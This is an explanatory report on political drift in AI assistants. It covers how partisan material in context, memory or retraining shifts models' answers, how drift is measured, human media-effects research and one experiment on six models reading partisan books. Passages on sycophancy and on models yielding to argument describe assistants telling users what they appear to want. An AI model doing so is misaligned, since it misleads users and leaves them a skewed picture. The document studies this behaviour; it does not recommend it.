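# Political drift in AI assistants that read partisan material

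## What political drift in an assistant is and how it is measured

Political drift is a change in an AI assistant's political answers or choices caused by material it encounters after release. Some of this material is partisan text that users supply, such as a party manifesto to summarise, a news article to explain or a long argument typed into the chat window. Researchers measure drift against the assistant's baseline position, which is how it answers questions about subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes when it has been given nothing relevant to read.

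Drift matters partly because the usual tests miss it. Jiayi Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that a standard evaluation resets the model between questions. In ordinary use, an assistant often answers with earlier conversation still in its context. By the time someone asks it about rent control, it may have read an hour of that person's opinions, and a test without that history is a poor guide to how it will answer.

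### How partisan material gets in

An AI assistant is built on a language model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. The developer sets the weights in training, first on an enormous collection of text and then on examples and feedback that teach the model to behave as an assistant. After release, the weights do not change unless the developer trains the model again.

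An assistant that seems to have learned something from a document has the same weights it had before reading it. The document is in its context, which is all the text the model receives as input when it answers. *Context windows*, a technical guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the context as a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training text. The context includes every message, uploaded document and search result, as well as the model's own replies, which become part of the input for the next turn. Newer Claude models have room for a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for several long books. Context and training are easily confused. Geng's article, for example, opens with a model "trained" on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy, when the model had only read them in its context.

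The context also holds the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises these instructions periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and reinforces this with explicit neutrality instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt. A researcher who tests Claude through the API therefore tests it without some of the text meant to keep it even-handed.

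Partisan material can enter the context when the user pastes or uploads it. It can also come from retrieval, in which software fetches documents, often by web search, and adds them to the context before the model answers. The user may never look at most of those pages. Partisan material can also build up during the conversation, as the user argues a case and the assistant replies.

Memory, a product feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, can let partisan material from one conversation affect another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can use. Memory can also change the wording of a web search. OpenAI gives the example of a dietary preference refining a restaurant search, and a remembered political preference could presumably refine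 a news search in a similar way. Developers set limits on memory. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* described memory as on by default for consumer plans, with topics such as beliefs left out unless the user chooses to include them.

Later retraining is a slower route to drift, and it changes the model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches that setting off. Published text can also enter training if a developer collects it for the next round. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies, including pretraining experiments and audits of commercial systems, to show that government control of the media already influences what models write, through their training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for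 state media in training collections to 114 languages. Material that enters through retraining shifts the model's baseline for every user at once. Detecting that shift requires comparing an older version of the model with a newer one, because comparing an assistant's answers with and without a document will not reveal it.

### The definition

For everything that enters through the context, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, give a compact definition. Let *x* be a question, *y* an answer and *c* the material the model has read. Drift is the change

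p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where the left side is the probability of the answer when the model has read nothing and the right side is its probability after the reading. Suppose an assistant supports a higher minimum wage in 80 of 100 separate conversations. After a long pamphlet against the policy, it supports it in 55 of 100. The drift on that question is 25 points.

In a real product, the context that ∅ stands for is never quite empty, because it still contains the system prompt. A fair comparison therefore keeps the system prompt on both sides and changes only the reading material. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used the same method to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer it infers the user wants. They replayed each conversation twice, once with a line of pushback from the user and once with only that line deleted. They could then attribute any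 average difference between the two versions to that line.

Geng and colleagues say they study "belief", but they measure only the answers a model gives and the actions it takes, and they add that its internal state may not match either one. This report uses "belief" in the same limited sense, to refer to those answers and actions. The measurements do not depend on whether anything inside the model deserves to be called belief.

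The definition also does not make drift a fault. A model drifts whether it revises its answer because of a sound report on crime figures or because of a rant. Huang and Zhang criticize the standard measure of sycophancy for likewise failing to distinguish corrections from capitulations. They could separate the two on arithmetic questions, which have right answers, but most political questions have no such answer to check against.

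### Position, action and slant

Political drift can appear in what an assistant states, what it does, and how it words an answer. A test of one can miss drift in the others.

The stated position is the side the assistant takes when someone asks it directly. Geng and colleagues had the model choose between a statement in support and a statement in opposition on each of 51 policy topics.

An action is a choice the model makes while carrying out a task with software tools. In one task, the model staffs a border checkpoint, where it can list and inspect pending applications and approve or deny each one. In the published example, a French business traveller has no documents on file, and the model denies entry. A second model, acting as judge, scored the denial as support for stricter immigration controls. That scoring is debatable, since a clerk of any politics might turn away a traveller without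 papers. A change in the decision after reading is therefore more informative than the decision itself. The definition of drift is the same as for answers, with an action *a* in place of the answer: p(a | x, ∅) → p(a | x, c). Across the tests, changes in answers and actions often occurred together, but their sizes differed, and a model could change its stated position without acting on it, or the reverse.

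Slant is the degree to which an answer favours one side through selection, emphasis or wording, whether or not it takes a position. An assistant that declines to pick a side on gun control but gives four arguments for it and one against is slanted in a way that a multiple-choice test cannot detect. Measuring slant therefore requires judging the prose. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the grader is instructed to compare a response with a left-wing and a right-wing sample text and rate it on a five-point scale, where 1 is as slanted as the left-wing sample, 3 is balanced and 5 is as slanted as the right-wing sample.

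### Baseline lean

Models have political tendencies before a user shows them anything. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and found that all of them clustered left of the Swiss parliament's centre. The training text is one plausible source. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites earlier work by Ceron and colleagues, who ran a left-right classifier over English training data and found a left-leaning majority.

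This lean is where the assistant starts, and drift is movement away from it. An assistant can lean strongly without drifting, or start in the centre and shift towards whatever it read last. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring both. They took their baseline from national election surveys, whose questions avoid openly partisan wording.

An assistant's baseline, though, depends on how it is measured. When Barmettler put 48 real Swiss referenda to flagship models, the eight that answered often enough to analyse agreed most with centre parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) notes in its review of the field that measured positions also shift with phrasing, answer format and the order of the options. A claim of drift therefore applies to the specific questions and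 the way they were asked, and the tests before and after must match exactly.

### Random variation

An assistant can also answer the same question differently when nothing has changed. A language model produces probabilities for the next word, and the software usually draws from them at random, so a model whose answers favour one side nine times in ten will sometimes give an answer that favours the other.

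Consistency between repeated runs varies by model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered as 340 survey respondents, ten times over. On an item about vaccine safety, agreement between the runs was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. When a setting called temperature is zero, a model always picks its most likely next word, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that repeat tests are still necessary. Small differences in computer arithmetic can change the output, and a developer may update the model without announcing it.

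The remedy is to run the baseline twice and measure how much the answers change on their own. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports such reruns on three sets of choice questions. The answers moved by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points when nothing was changed and by 12 to 18 points when the prompt contained something meant to influence the choice. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but it could explain a drift of two or three points reported from a single run.

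### Flip rate and net shift

Two numbers summarise most experiments on drift. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the assistant's answer changes sides, in either direction, after it reads the material. The net shift is the change in the share of answers on one side, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

An assistant might give left-leaning answers to 30 of 50 political questions and right-leaning answers to the other 20, then read a political book and answer the same questions again.

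| | Right after reading | Left after reading | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before reading | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Left before reading | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total after | 24 | 26 | 50 |

Eight answers flipped to the right and four to the left. The flip rate is (8 + 4) / 50, or 24%. The net shift is (8 − 4) / 50, or 8 points to the right, which is the rise in right-wing answers from 40% to 48%. If all twelve flips had gone to the right, the flip rate would still be 24%, but the net shift would be 24 points. With six flips each way, the net shift would be zero and the totals would stay the same, even though twelve answers had changed. The headline percentages in Geng and colleagues' reading experiment are shares of answers that changed, so they are flip rates. The paper shows the net direction separately.

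Random variation can only add to the flip rate. It tends to cancel out in the net shift, though perhaps not completely in a small sample. If a model gives one of two answers with probability *p*, two independent tries disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when the model is evenly split. Suppose the model is evenly split on 10 of the 50 questions and always gives the same answer to each of the other 40. Then about five answers will flip between two tests even if the model reads nothing in between, a flip rate of 10% from random variation alone.

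*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of models that grade other texts, checks direction by counting the flips each way and calculating how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. For eight flips against four, a fair coin would do so about 39% of the time, so the 8-point shift in the example would be weak evidence that the book pushed the assistant to the right. Showing that it did would require more questions, or many repetitions of each.

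Measured drift also depends on the choice of questions. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, which used everyday moral dilemmas, a user's mildly worded contrary opinion moved answers about 40 points more where the model was close to evenly split than where its repeated answers had all agreed. The same model will therefore look easier to sway on a questionnaire full of questions it is split on than on one full of questions it answers consistently.

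Both measures also leave out shifts that don't change the assistant's usual answer. A fall in support for a policy from 95% to 55% doesn't count as a flip, while a fall from 51% to 49% does. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two patients should receive treatment. The largest shift in any model's probabilities occurred when DeepSeek V4 Flash was told that one patient was a caregiver, yet its flip rate was only 19% because it had often started well below 50%.

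Graded scales catch such movement, but the sign of a score doesn't always show its political direction. Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and they counted movement away from the model's starting side as positive. On a question about gun control, a model that goes from 30 to 45 and a model that goes from 70 to 55 both score +15, although one has moved towards gun control and the other away from it. The average of these scores shows how far models moved from their starting positions, but the raw answers are needed to tell whether they moved left or right.

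## What partisan reading and unwelcome facts do to people

Political scientists have studied how partisan material affects people for much longer than anyone has studied how it affects AI assistants. Their main difficulty is that people choose their own news. A regular viewer of Fox News, the conservative American channel, may hold conservative views because she watches it, or she may watch it because she already held those views. Field experiments can separate these explanations. Researchers pay or nudge a randomly chosen group of participants to change what they read or watch in their daily lives, and later ask all participants the same questions.

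The result is a net shift, the difference between the average answers of two groups. Researchers don't know how a particular viewer would have answered had she kept her old habits, because they can't reset a person and ask again, as they can with an assistant.

### Changing what people watch and read

Some of the clearest shifts in attitude came from a television experiment. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel with a less conservative audience, for 30 days during the 2020 presidential campaign. They used quizzes about what had aired to check that people were watching. The sample was roughly 800 people, 92% of them Republicans, who reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable*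 (2022). More than 300 of them were in the group that switched to CNN.

At the end of the month, the switchers' views differed from the others' on questions that the two channels had covered differently. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that the switchers were 6 points more likely to think other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to think Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also thought worse of Donald Trump and noticed more bias in Fox, but they did not change party. Most went back to Fox afterwards, and Kalla told the magazine that many of the effects seemed to have worn off, although the later data are inconclusive.

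*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) tested a milder intervention on a much larger sample. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited American Facebook users through advertisements, and 37,494 of them completed a first survey. At the end of the survey, he invited a random third to follow as many as four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and HuffPost, and another third to follow as many as four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The National Review*. The rest got no invitation. He didn't pay anyone to subscribe, and about half of the people he invited followed at least one outlet. From then on, Facebook's software selected which of the outlets' posts each person saw.

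About two months later, 17,635 of them answered a second survey. Among those whose browsing Levy could track, the two invitations had pushed people's Facebook feeds apart by 36% of the gap between liberals' and conservatives' feeds in the control group. But participants' opinions had not changed. Levy combined questions about issues and politicians in the news into one index, and the invitations moved it by 0.005 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average). The sample was large enough to show that an effect above 0.8% of the difference between liberals and conservatives was unlikely.

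People's feelings about the other party did change slightly. Levy asked people to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Compared with an invitation to subscribe to like-minded outlets, an invitation to subscribe to opposing ones narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by 0.58 degrees, or 0.96 degrees among those who subscribed. That estimate is only marginally significant on its own, though a broader index of hostility moved the same way. For comparison, the gap among the American public widened by somewhere between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016.

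In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,037 people during the 2018 midterm campaign. For a month, a third of them had Fox News as their browser's home page, a third had HuffPost, and a third changed nothing. Records of about 19 million web visits show that the new reading habits lasted at least eight weeks. According to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust in mainstream press* (2021), the sites did little to change opinions but lowered trust in the mainstream press.

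The largest of the recent tests that measured attitudes during a campaign reduced people's exposure to partisan material. In 2020, a team that included Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, recruited 23,377 consenting Facebook users and showed a random subset of them less content from like-minded sources from 24 September to 23 December. The team measured attitudes after the election, while the change was still in force. It stated its finding in the title of its paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

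### Why some experiments find movement and others almost none

Dose is part of the answer. Levy's invitation to opposing outlets raised visits to their websites by 79%, but only from 1.70 to 3.04 visits over two weeks. The Fox viewers had been watching two hours of partisan television a day and gave up some of it for a month. The number of weeks is a poor measure of dose, though. The Facebook change lasted three times as long as the CNN experiment, but it reduced one kind of post in a feed full of other things and didn't make a sustained case for anything.

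People's own choices and Facebook's software also affect which outlets they see. In Levy's experiment, about half of the participants declined every outlet they were offered, and Facebook showed those who subscribed fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala used survey answers linked to browsing records to show that partisans are hostile to the other side's news sources but rarely encounter them. Peterson and Kagalwala argue that much of this hostility rests on inaccurate stereotypes, which contact with the source can correct. If so, the people with the most to learn from an opposing outlet are also the least likely to open it, and an experiment that lets them choose whether to read it will find less attitude change than one that pays them to.

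The effect of new information also depends on what the reader already knows. Broockman and Kalla explain their result with what they call partisan coverage filtering. As Picot describes it in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, networks select information according to whether it helps their side. CNN gave far more time than Fox to the severity of the pandemic, and Fox repeatedly implied that Biden wanted to defund the police. A viewer can respond sensibly to every fact she hears and still get a lopsided picture, because she never hears the others. CNN gave the viewers in the study a month of facts that were new to them, and their beliefs changed on those subjects. A month of CNN probably has less effect on party loyalty, because a committed Republican has already heard the case against her party many times.

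The experiments also measured different outcomes. Media can change what people think about an issue, but it can also change which issues they think about, which political scientists call an agenda effect. The abstract of Broockman and Kalla's working paper, as quoted by the liberal media-monitoring group Media Matters, reports changes in beliefs, attitudes and perceptions of issues' importance. A viewer may keep her opinion of tax cuts but come to care more about the pandemic. An index of policy opinions would miss that change, although it might decide her vote. Levy's null result on opinions and his small positive result on hostility came from the same people in the same survey.

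### The backfire effect

In the findings so far, people either moved towards the material or hardly moved. For about a decade, much of the attention went to the more alarming idea that unwelcome facts push people the other way.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a realistic mock news article in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a passage debunking it. In the first experiment, the article quoted President George W. Bush in a way that suggested Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. The correction described an official American report that had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among everyone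 else, agreement was lower with the correction (13%) than without it (22%).

That experiment included only 33 conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version the following spring, with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who did not see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. A correction about stem cell research, aimed at a mistake more common on the left, failed to persuade liberals but did not strengthen the mistaken belief.

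In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that his earlier work with Reifler found a backfire effect in two of five experiments. They had concluded only that corrections can sometimes increase misperceptions in the group most inclined to hold them. Others treated this as a general law. ABC News, for instance, told its audience that people who encounter facts that contradict their beliefs either ignore or twist those facts.

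In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) looked for the effect where theory predicted it would be strongest. Over five experiments, they gave more than 10,100 people corrections on 52 politically divisive issues, and none of the corrections backfired. In a later study with Nyhan and Reifler, they found that correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

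Unwelcome material includes arguments as well as factual corrections. A person might accept a statistic about crime but become more opposed to gun control after reading an argument for it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for this broader reaction, which they called backlash, in three large survey experiments published in 2018. They found none either.

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) noticed in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* that almost all reported cases of the effect came from subgroups, and that the subgroup differed from study to study. In one study it was Republicans with a strong interest in politics, in another politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, and in others people with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines or the most concern about side effects. A researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find one that moved the wrong way by chance.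 When another researcher repeated one of the vaccine experiments with the same methods and questions, the effect did not appear.

The review also covers a second theory, that a correction backfires because it has to repeat the myth to deny it, which makes the myth familiar. The best-known evidence for this is an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccines. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports that a more careful rerun of a later vaccine experiment found no such backfire. However, people do become more inclined to believe a claim they have met before if nobody corrects it. This illusory truth effect is well established, and partisan material often repeats its claims and seldom corrects them.

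### How an unreliable question produces a reversal

Swire-Thompson and her co-authors suspected that much of the apparent backfire was measurement error. In the studies they reviewed, 37% of the measures that relied on a single question showed a backfire effect, compared with 8% of those that combined several questions. Single questions tend to be noisy, because the same person asked twice can give different answers for no particular reason.

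Noise of this kind has a direction for anyone who starts near the end of a scale. Let *m* be the group's average answer, *x* one person's first answer, and *r* the correlation between first and second answers when nothing happens in between. If answers are equally spread out both times, the best linear prediction of the second answer is

m + r(x − m)

If someone first answers 2 on a belief scale from 0 to 10 with an average of 5, her expected second answer is 2.45 when the question's reliability, *r*, is 0.85, and 3.8 when it is 0.40. If a correction lowers both second answers by one point, she ends at 1.45 on the reliable question, below where she began. On the unreliable one she ends at 2.8, so the correction seems to have strengthened her belief in the myth. Statisticians call this drift toward the average regression to the mean. A control group that answers twice and reads nothing will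 show the same drift, but most studies that compared people before and after a correction had no such group.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two nearly identical experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans. Participants used a 0-to-10 scale to rate 21 false claims on subjects from the gender pay gap to whether Marmite contains meat. One group read a correction after each claim and the other did not. Three weeks later everyone rated the claims again. The researchers counted a rise of two points or more as a backfire.

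By that count, corrections backfired for an average of 12.65% of people per claim in the first experiment, but 24.03% of people in the control group showed a rise that large without reading a correction. In both experiments, such a rise was no more common with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims.

Apparent backfire rates varied widely between claims, from about 5% to 32% in the first experiment. Much of that variation was explained by the reliability of the question, which had a correlation with the backfire rate of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Noisier questions seemed to backfire more often. How important people thought a claim was, to themselves or to society, had no significant relation to the rate, although the theory that people are defending their worldview predicts one. Strongly held beliefs weren't more likely to backfire either. If anything,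 weakly held ones were, which would be expected if people near the bottom of the scale were drifting back towards the middle.

Random variation inflates this backfire rate, just as it inflates the flip rate in tests of assistants. But even a well-written question can have low reliability. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that some people have no settled view on whether testosterone treatment helps older men's memory, so they make up an answer each time.

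Measurement error may not explain every case. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) reports an experiment where some participants had reason to distrust whoever issued the correction. When answering in their own words, these people relied on the false claim more after reading a correction to it. One of them reasoned that if "they" said a sports arena had not caused the government's deficit, it probably had. The same experiment showed no backfire on rating scales. This effect is much narrower than the original idea, since it depends on distrust of the source and on one way of asking. But the reasoning is not absurd, because a denial from someone known to lie is some evidence for the thing denied.

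### The Twitter experiment

The hardest result to dismiss comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent figures on the opposing side. They paid up to $18 more to people who answered weekly questions about the messages.

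At the end of the month, Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who had not, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred such experiments. Democrats who had received it were 0.02 points more liberal than those who had not, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

The objections to earlier backfire studies mostly don't apply to this one. The study used a highly consistent ten-question scale and a randomised control group, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference. The researchers also preregistered their prediction that any backfire would be stronger among conservatives, so they didn't single out Republicans after seeing the data.

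The safer estimate of the effect is 0.12 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Accounts of the study often give 0.60 points, the estimate for Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly. That estimate attributes the whole group's movement to the 53 people who fully followed the instructions, and assumes that the offer affected nobody else. Stricter definitions of compliance give larger estimates, largely because they divide the same movement among fewer people, but the statistical evidence is about equally strong under each definition.

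Bail and colleagues could not say whether people were reacting to opposing arguments or simply to more politics than usual. They also noted that some of the reaction may have been to who wrote the messages, because the liberal account reposted more messages from women and members of ethnic minorities, and because prominent partisans are more extreme than ordinary voters.

Levy, whose sample was more than ten times as large, looked for the same pattern but did not find it. He suggests two explanations. A politician from the other party may be more irritating than a news outlet that leans that way. Also, Bail's participants had a financial reason to keep reading things they would normally have scrolled past, while Levy's could ignore whatever annoyed them. But Broockman and Kalla also paid strong partisans to watch the other side's coverage, and those viewers moved towards it, which weakens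 the second explanation.

The first explanation has been partly tested. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* reports an experiment with 958 Americans who were already taking part in a longer study of their opinions and web browsing. The material came from the far end of the opposing side, which should be the most likely to provoke a reaction against it, but it provoked little. The Twitter result may therefore be specific to a month of messages from rival politicians, or it may be a fluke. One small effect, in one of two parties, is not enough evidence to decide between these possibilities.

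### What the human results predict

False beliefs can last for years, even if corrections usually work. In 2015, more than a decade after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction there. Nyhan attributes much of this persistence to the fading effect of corrections. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. A correction typically arrives once, while people keep hearing the version they prefer from politicians and media on their own side. Most people never see the correction at all. Of the Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check.

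He also describes parallel updating. People who start far apart often move in the same direction when they read the same facts, so both sides end up better informed but about as far apart as before. They may then fit the new fact into their old outlook, for instance by accepting that the economy got worse but blaming someone else for it. Beliefs about facts therefore tend to change more readily than opinions about policy.

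These results suggest what to expect from any reader of partisan material, human or not. The reader's views should move towards the material, usually by a few percentage points and sometimes by too little to detect. They should move most on specific questions where the material contains facts new to the reader, and least on broad loyalties and familiar disputes. Readers who start on opposite sides should move in the same direction. The effect should shrink once the reading stops, especially if the reader returns to earlier sources. Movement away from the material should be rare, and anyone who reports it needs to show that it is larger than the change on the same questions without the reading.

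These findings about people may not apply to an assistant. The field experiments mostly shifted people's media diet towards one side for a few weeks while they kept their other sources. They did not present both cases side by side, as deliberative polls do. An assistant can take in several books' worth of argument before answering a single question, and it cannot skip unwelcome passages as a person can. People's memory of a television programme fades, but a pamphlet in an assistant's context remains there word for word until the conversation ends or the software removes it.

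## What one-sided reading does to an assistant's answers

An assistant can hold an entire political book in its context while it answers. In an experiment published in November 2025, Geng and colleagues tested how such reading affects a model's answers to policy questions. They asked six language models 51 questions, gave each model a long text from one side of politics to read, and then asked the questions again. They did not train the models, so any effect of the text came through the context.

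### The questions and the texts

The questions included gun control, abortion, the death penalty, Supreme Court term limits and a ban on stock buybacks. Geng and colleagues published a template for support-or-oppose questions that requires the model to give a reason and then choose one letter without hedging. A deployed assistant would often decline to take a side on abortion. The test therefore shows which way a model leans when it must choose, which may differ from what a user would see.

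The reading was fourteen texts, seven conservative and seven progressive. The conservative texts included Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, and *Mandate for Leadership*, a policy programme for a conservative American government. The progressive texts included works by Karl Marx, Simone de Beauvoir and John Rawls, and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. Texts were up to 80,000 words long.

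The models had to read the text and summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", but they were not asked to adopt the author's view. When they answered the questions again, their context held both the book and their own summary of it, so the design can't separate the effect of the book from that of the summary.

Geng and colleagues also ran a version, which they called research, in which the model received only a title. It had to search the web for material about the work and summarise the main points. This is closer to what an assistant does when a user asks for a briefing on an unfamiliar book.

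After each task, the models also did small jobs, such as staffing the border checkpoint. Judging by the percentages in the results, these jobs covered about 39 of the 51 topics.

### How many answers changed

The table shows flip rates for the four commercial models, averaged over the fourteen titles from Geng and colleagues' book-by-book results.

| Model | Stated positions after reading | Stated positions after research | Actions after reading | Actions after research |
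|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27% | 11% | 33% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 11% | 19% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 10% | 28% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 2% | 11% | 10% |

After reading, Grok 4's flip rate was 27.2% for stated positions, which is the result people quote most often, and 32.5% for actions. Its average for actions after research was 23.3%. GPT-5 was the steadiest of the four assistants on every measure.

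Geng and colleagues report net shifts by political side for the other two models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1, which have publicly available weights. After reading the conservative texts, DeepSeek V3.1 moved 11.5 points to the right in its stated positions and 11.2 points in its actions. GPT-OSS-120B's stated positions moved by less than a point.

All four commercial models changed their stated positions less after doing research than after reading. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright restrictions. The developers limit how much protected text a model may copy, so models doing research tended to collect short excerpts and write brief summaries, and much less of the author's argument entered their context.

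The same paper reports a much larger figure, 54.7% for GPT-5, which is often quoted with these results but isn't about politics. It comes from a separate experiment on moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, in which another model argued against GPT-5's position for ten rounds. The figure reached 72.7% when the other model relied on facts and data. Unlike a book, an opponent can answer every objection, and GPT-5 was the hardest model to move by reading even though it moved easily in debate.

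### Which way the answers moved

Writing for AIhub, Geng reports that models shifted towards conservative positions after reading conservative texts and towards progressive positions after reading progressive ones. The averages in the table can't show this because they pool seven texts that push right with seven that push left. Even if every change followed the text, Grok 4's 27.2% would combine movements in opposite directions, so it is not a 27-point shift in either direction.

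The assistants changed more of their stated positions after reading a conservative text than after a progressive one. Grok 4 changed 34% after a conservative text and 20% after a progressive one. The figures were 27% and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 15% and 6% for GPT-5, and 15% and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Conservative books changed more of the models' answers than progressive books did. Geng and colleagues explain this by the models' starting positions, which were mostly progressive and left more room to move right. Before reading anything, GPT-5 took the conservative side on 11 of the 51 topics, so a conservative book could change 40 answers and a progressive book only 11. If every answer on the opposing side were equally likely to change, the conservative books would produce 40/11, or about 3.6, times as many changes. The actual ratio for GPT-5 was 2.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with 17 conservative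 answers, so its expected ratio was 2.0, and its actual ratio was 1.4. For these two models, the starting positions are enough to explain the whole imbalance, without assuming that conservative writing is more persuasive.

The same problem affects the 0-to-100 agreement scale. After conservative texts, Grok 4's ratings moved an average of 37 points away from the side it had started on. After progressive texts, the average movement was almost exactly zero, although a fifth of its two-way answers had changed. This is partly because the scoring counts a change as negative when a progressive book strengthens an already progressive answer, which can cancel the positive change from a conservative answer that has weakened.

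The results also depend on which books are chosen. *Mandate for Leadership* takes positions on many of the subjects in the questionnaire, and it changed 31% of GPT-5's answers. Burke's 1790 book on the French Revolution changed 2%. Jürgen Habermas's history of the public sphere, on the progressive list, has little bearing on rent control or the child tax credit. Machiavelli's *The Prince* is on the conservative list, though he was hardly a conservative like Kirk or Scruton. With seven books on each list, one or two such choices can change the comparison between left and right considerably, and a different fourteen might well give a different ranking.

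However, relevance to the question is not the whole story, since hiding the sentences closest to a topic did not reliably shrink the change.

### More text adds little after a point

Geng and colleagues compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of reading to test whether longer texts have a larger effect. The models' positions shifted early and, beyond a certain point, generally stopped shifting even when the text became much longer.

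The effect also levelled off in an experiment with a different kind of context. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models made yes-or-no judgments about computer code, forum comments and meals after a conversation in which most of the earlier answers had been "yes" or most had been "no". The history moved the next answer by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. None of the questions were political, and the models were following their own previous answers, so this is only indirect evidence about partisan reading. But it suggests that a document doesn't have to be long to shift a model's answers. If most of the effect comes from the first few thousand tokens, a magazine article might have much of the effect of a book.

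### Separating the reading from random variation

The study's main weakness is that it lacks two controls. Geng and colleagues did not ask the questions a second time with no reading in between, and they did not give the models an unrelated book of the same length. Some of the answers that flipped might therefore have changed anyway.

Geng's article cites statistical tests with p-values below 0.05 as a sign that the shifts are systematic. The paper compares each model's average flip rate with zero. A flip rate can't be negative, so a model that answered a few questions inconsistently would tend to pass this test even if it had read no partisan material. Another test shows that the four commercial models differed from one another, but this could be because some models are more erratic than others.

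How often a model's answers ordinarily change when a question is repeated depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers had a language model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the exercise. The recommendation changed in 15% of cases, though the parties' overall shares stayed practically the same. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares models with people, who switched sides on a question 8.1% of the time when they answered it again ten days later. Standard methods for making the model Qwen imitate survey respondents gave rates of 14.9% to 18.1%. With another model, Gemma, nearly every method gave a lower rate than the human one.

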